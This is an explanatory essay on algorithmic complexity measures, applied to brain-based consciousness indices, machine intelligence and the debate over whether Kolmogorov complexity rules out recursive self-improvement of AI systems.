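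Anaesthesia offers one such comparison. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) explains that propofol and xenon usually leave people both unresponsive and unconscious, while people on ketamine may be unresponsive but still have experiences, much as in a dream. An index of consciousness should separate these cases, which a test of responsiveness would treat alike. The trial protocol *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)* (2025) notes that only one study has combined the magnetic pulse with brain recordings during dexmedetomidine sedation, and that the drug's effect on the complexity of the brain's response to the pulse is unknown.

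Other ways of analysing the response give similar results. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025) breaks the 300 milliseconds of activity down into independent patterns of change. Describing the activity took fewer patterns in patients with disorders of consciousness than in healthy people, and most of the change in the patients' activity came soon after the pulse. Studies have also linked consciousness to other measures of complexity. The review *Consciousness and complexity* found 182 original studies that used a measure of complexity to study consciousness in people. It excluded work based only on animals or models.

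### Noise, lamps and other machines

Repeating the pulse many times largely prevents a brain full of random activity from getting the highest index, even though random codes have the highest Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers look for responses that recur at the same place and delay. Random activity differs from one repetition to the next, so it fails the statistical test and leaves zeros in the table. If no response is significant, there is nothing to compress. The test has to be strict, because dividing by the entropy would give a high index to a table with only a few stray 1s.

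*Segregated brain state during hypnosis* describes a value of one as the mark of a completely segregated or random system. A random table would score about one, but ordinary noise does not produce such a table, because the pattern has to look irregular and also recur after every pulse.

The pulse also reveals more than watching the brain at rest does. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* points out that similar activity can occur in conscious and unconscious people. Disturbing the brain shows what that activity can lead to, including how far an effect spreads and whether different areas influence one another.

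The index works because it detects a biological failure that often seems to occur when human brains lose consciousness. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) links the low complexity in unresponsive patients to brief silences, like those of deep sleep, when neurons stop firing. Such a silence interrupts the chain of effects that the pulse would otherwise set off.

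An arbitrary machine does not have to fail in the same way. A panel of 62 lamps could be connected to a memory that holds 18,600 coin tosses, one for each lamp in each of 300 milliseconds, and play back this pattern whenever a pulse arrives. The response is the same every time, so all of it passes the statistical test. The pattern is also almost certainly incompressible, so the panel scores near the maximum with about 2.3 kilobytes of memory. A computer with good error correction could undo the disturbance at once and score near zero, whatever program it was running.

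Neither example counts against the index as a medical test, because doctors use it on people, in whom a complex response to the pulse goes together with consciousness closely enough to be useful. The cut-off of 0.31 was derived from human brains. We have no comparable set of machines, some known to be conscious and others known not to be, from which to derive a cut-off for machines.

In *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems*, Zenil (2014) proposes a version for machines. We start a system in many conditions, compress the record of what it does each time, and measure how much the compressed length varies and how this variation grows. Zenil wants to exclude both a robot that never reacts and one that acts at random. A rock gets a very low value because nothing we do to it makes it compute.

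Rule 110 scores highly by this standard. It is a row of cells that each switch on or off according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. Eight bits specify the rule, yet with suitable starting conditions it can carry out any computation. Few people would call Rule 110 a mind, although it may be reasonable to require an intelligent machine to have what Zenil's score measures, which is how readily we can program a system.

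Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, propose that compression is necessary for minds and consciousness but not sufficient, since image files on a hard drive are compressed too. They argue that a table with a reply for every possible conversation would not fit in the observable universe, so a human brain must use a more compact method. This is a good reason to expect compression in any mind we could build or meet, but it does not show that an impossibly large table would lack a mind. By Legg and Hutter's standard, a large enough table would be highly intelligent.

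## Arguments from a mind's complexity to its abilities

Some people argue that complexity limits what a mind can do. A program that receives no input provably cannot output anything much more complex than itself. So if greater ability required greater complexity, no such program could build a mind much more able than itself. But greater ability does not require greater complexity in general, though it does for one very demanding kind of prediction.

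### What a program can output

Suppose that a program p runs without any input and outputs another program, q. Take the shortest program that prints p's code, and add a fixed instruction to run the code it prints. The result outputs q, so

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the length of the added instruction and does not depend on p or q. The complexity of p's behaviour gives a similar bound, because any program that behaves like p also outputs q.

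The bound grows very little, even over many generations. If p₁ outputs p₂, p₂ outputs p₃ and so on, a program that contains p₁ and the number n can run the series and print the n-th program. Writing n in a form that marks its own end takes about log n + 2 log log n bits, so after a million generations the complexity has risen by at most about 30 bits plus a constant. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the n-th program in a self-improving series is at most of order log n. The paper concludes that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice, which follows only if complexity measures knowledge.

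Input, including coin tosses, loosens the bound much more. If p reads a string x before it outputs q, K(q) can be as high as K(p) + K(x), plus a small term for marking where one description ends and the other begins. A program that reads a megabyte of incompressible data can output something about eight million bits more complex than itself.

The bound also applies only to the complete output. A short program can print every string of a million bits, but most of these strings individually have a complexity of about a million bits. A program that prints only one of them must specify which one, and that usually takes about a million bits. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky supposes that the laws of physics fit into 500 bits. A program of about that length could then simulate the universe, but a program that printed only Earth would have to be vastly longer.

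### Predicting every simple sequence

In one case, greater ability does require greater complexity. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considers infinite sequences of bits that a program can write. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and outputs a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proves two theorems:

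- There is a constant c such that, for every n, any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity at most n has a complexity greater than n − c.
- Take any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n". There is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove any true statement of this form.

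The proof of the first theorem adds a count of bits to Putnam's diagonal argument, which constructs a sequence whose every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 101010…, and every guess is wrong. A program for the sequence needs only the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most a constant c bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n, then this sequence, which it fails to learn, must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity must be above n − c.

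The bound is nearly exact, because a predictor of about n + 2 log n bits plus a constant is enough. It contains the number of programs of up to n bits that go on writing forever, and uses this number much as we used the number of halting machines to fill in a property table. For n = 1,000, the predictor is about 1,021 bits long, plus the constant.

For the second theorem, suppose the system could prove such a statement for some large n. A program could search the system's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement for that n, and then output the predictor. The program would need only about log n bits to specify n, plus a constant. But if whatever the system proves about predictors is true, the predictor has a complexity above n − c, so a program that short cannot output it once n is large enough. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system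 and universal machine. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

The first theorem is about learning every sequence up to a given complexity, but a very simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it begins with a million random bits.

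Legg also shows that, if predictors have unlimited time, only sequences that are extremely slow to compute require a complex one. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can write in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It then finds the first program on a fixed list whose output matches the bits so far, and predicts that program's next output bit. This takes up to about 6 × 10^60 steps after only 100 bits, so the predictor is far too slow to use in practice.

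### The argument against recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and so on. A Twitter user called atroyn argued that Kolmogorov complexity makes it impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

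1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
4. To improve itself, a program would therefore have to output a program more complex than itself.
5. No program can do this.

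We can accept the definition of intelligence for the sake of argument, and step 2 is true. Step 5 is true of programs without input, apart from the constant. Step 3 is wrong, and step 4 depends on it.

In defence of step 3, atroyn says that a program's complexity is the minimum its level of intelligence requires, so no simpler program could predict equally well. But K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p itself, or for exactly p's behaviour, including its mistakes. A different program might be simpler and predict better. One commenter imagines a predictor that stores a hundred points on the path of a ball thrown on the Moon and joins them with straight lines. Another predictor stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second predictor is more accurate, and it is probably also less complex if the hundred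 points contain random measurement errors.

The post makes the same point about reasoning in general. A short program can specify an ideal reasoner by stating its prior, such as Solomonoff's, and a way to approximate it. A flawed reasoner can need a much longer program, because the program must specify exactly how it goes wrong in each case. For example, replacing the first million guesses of Legg's short predictor with a fixed list of coin tosses makes it a worse predictor and about a million bits more complex.

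Some commenters read atroyn as assuming that no shorter program predicts as accurately as the first one. A better predictor then can't be simpler, and the first program can output only those better predictors that are at most c bits more complex than it is. This assumption repairs step 3, but few programs meet it, and one that people wrote is very unlikely to. A program that doesn't meet it could output a better predictor that is also simpler. Even the shortest predictor might build a series of better programs while working out its answer, and we would probably call that self-improvement.

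Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. AlphaZero is a program that learns games such as chess and Go by playing against itself. One commenter compares AlphaZero after one game with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. The code for the two differs only in the roughly four characters that specify the number of games, so their complexities are almost equal. But anyone who wants a strong opponent without waiting for 10^20 games will prefer the version that has already played them.

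AlphaZero's trained network takes megabytes to store, although the rules of chess and the learning method are short. If a fixed rule supplies the training program's random choices, the network has low Kolmogorov complexity, by the bound on outputs. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) think it would be absurd to conclude that AlphaZero has learned almost nothing. They attribute the problem to the assumption that an observer has unlimited computing power, and they test how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from a simple calculation.

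In one experiment, researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a rule of the same kind as Rule 110. The models quickly mastered Rule 15, made no progress on Rule 30 and kept improving on Rule 54. So calculations of the same length, with almost the same program, can give a limited learner very different amounts to learn.

A program can also improve just by becoming faster. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the change is useful. Legg's second theorem limits what such a program could prove about very general predictors, but does not stop the program from proving that a faster version gives the same answers.

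Real AI systems take in information from outside, so the bound on closed programs does not apply to them. One commenter suggests that without this exception, the argument would also show that evolution is impossible and that children cannot learn. Nobody can learn everything by reasoning alone. For example, we cannot find out how a hidden coin landed just by building a more intelligent successor. But a system may be able to read data it has not yet read, or prove new consequences of what it already knows. It could also run more copies of itself, and a million copies of a program are more complex than one by at most about 30 bits plus a constant.

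*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a narrower argument about language models that learn from their own outputs. A model does not improve merely by reproducing what it already does, so a self-improving system must also propose changes and judge them by some other criterion. This requirement is reasonable, but the criterion can be as simple as winning the game, as it is for AlphaZero.

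In September 2026, CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was growing stronger but could not yet sustain an acceleration by itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI.

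### Closed systems and the halting problem

A more careful version of the argument allows for outside information. On this version, a closed system cannot increase its complexity, so an AI must take in a great deal of sensory data to become more intelligent. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky denies that a system must become more complex to become more effective in the world.

The halting problem seems to connect a mind's complexity to its abilities. Suppose a solver correctly decides halting for every machine up to some size. We can build a machine that runs the solver on the machine's own code and then does the opposite of what the solver predicts. The solver cannot be right about this machine, whose size is at most the solver's complexity plus a constant. That size therefore limits the solver's range, and a closed system can never raise this limit by more than a constant.

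However, this is only an upper limit. Raising a system's complexity raises the limit but may not improve the system. As Yudkowsky points out, adding random bits would also raise the limit.

To show how far real solvers would fall short of the limit, Yudkowsky says he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. He may be too confident, at least for machines that start on a blank tape. A solver could store the 50-state machine that runs longest before halting and use its running time as a time limit for the others. By Lin and Rado's formula, 768 bits are enough to specify that machine, and a 500-state machine can hold about 11,000. Such a solver may well exist, but we could not distinguish it from the many that store the wrong machine. That supports his main point, because the solver's ability comes from having the right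 bits, and adding other bits would not help.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the senses could provide the right bits. Suppose a light in the sky flashed the correct answer for every machine. An observer could check the answers only if it could already solve the problem, and could rely on the light only if it had been built to trust it. If the light spelled out proofs instead, a closed system with unlimited memory could have found them by itself. It could work through every sensory experience possible within a given number of steps, along with its own reactions, without increasing its complexity. We can learn where in the universe we are by looking at the stars, but probably no mathematics that we could not have learned from a large enough simulation.

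Yudkowsky then imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, spreads between galaxies and builds a network of superintelligent minds. A person who wrote this program would be much more complex than the civilisation, because specifying one particular brain takes far more than 400 bits, but the civilisation would be far more powerful. The example assumes unlimited computing power and a very productive 400 bits. It shows that low complexity does not rule out great ability. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it does not show that a closed system on a laptop would get far. He also accepts that a closed mind could not improve its mathematics without limit, and it should not be able to find the busy beaver value S(100), for example.

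Yudkowsky dismisses as sophistry the objection that the 400-bit program is already as intelligent as the civilisation it produces. A whole planet's ecology may be implicit in one self-replicating strand of RNA, but the ecology can do much more in a given time.

### Measures that count running time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives the definition, which for our purposes is

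Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t : U outputs x from p within t steps }.

Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) explains that Kt is computable, unlike K. To find out whether Kt(x) is at most k, we run each program p of up to k bits for 2^(k−|p|) steps and see whether any outputs x.

Under Levin's measure, a program can output something more complex than itself. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) bounds the output's Levin complexity by the sum of the input's complexity, the program's complexity, the logarithm of the running time and a constant. The running time adds little, since even 10^40 steps contribute only about 133 bits. Anyone who thought abilities required high Levin complexity could therefore repeat atroyn's argument almost unchanged.

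We could instead set a fixed time limit and consider only programs that finish within it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes this as the best compression possible when decompression must be fast enough. If the limit is too short for AlphaZero's training, the training program no longer counts as a description of the trained network, whose complexity may then rise to millions of bits. The measured complexity therefore depends heavily on the limit. Legg's first theorem also has a counterpart for measures that count running time, because reversing a predictor's guess takes hardly any time.

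Charles Bennett (not the Bennett who measures complexity by counting facts) treats running time separately from program length, using a property he calls logical depth. His first idea, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes it, was to define the depth of a string as the running time of its shortest program. But a slightly longer program might be much faster, so he added a margin. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. In other words, any quicker explanation of the object contains at least s bits of arbitrary assumptions.

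The measures give very different results for a random string and a trained network. The last row assumes that AlphaZero takes 10^12 steps per game and that a fixed rule supplies its random choices:

| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Levin complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very low | About 20 bits higher | Shallow |
| A million coin tosses | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,020 bits | Shallow |
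| AlphaZero's network after 10^20 games | At most the length of the training program, plus a constant | At most about 106 bits more than that | Probably deep |

Coin tosses are shallow because the program that just prints them is fast and about as short as any other that produces them. The trained network is probably deep because nobody knows a short program that produces it much faster than training does. AlphaZero before training is what Bennett calls an ambitious object. It sets off a long calculation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out.

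Depth therefore answers the objection about AlphaZero better than Levin's measure does. It also fits Yudkowsky's simulated civilisation, which has low complexity but a very long history. Bennett gives a similar example. If a fixed rule had made every random choice in Earth's history, living things would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as now.

Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability (the slow growth law). But an object can quickly become deeper when something already deep is added from outside. Adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient makes the contents much deeper, while the millions of copies that then grow add little more depth. Similarly, a learner that reads a library can quickly acquire the results of centuries of work.

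Depth still does not measure ability. According to *Feasible Depth*, Bennett proved that the infinite table showing which programs halt is deep, and saw its depth as evidence of its usefulness. The number Ω contains the same answers in exponentially fewer bits, but it is random and shallow, because extracting the answers takes so long. A predictor that stores a deep string of wrong data can also be deeper than a simple predictor that is always right, so using depth does not make atroyn's third step valid.

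Nearly all codes are shallow, just as nearly all have close to the maximum Kolmogorov complexity for their length. A machine that halts at once can be very deep, because its unused states can store the result of a long and pointless calculation. Depth is not computable either. With enough effort we can prove that some objects are deep, but according to Bennett we cannot prove that any particular object is shallow.
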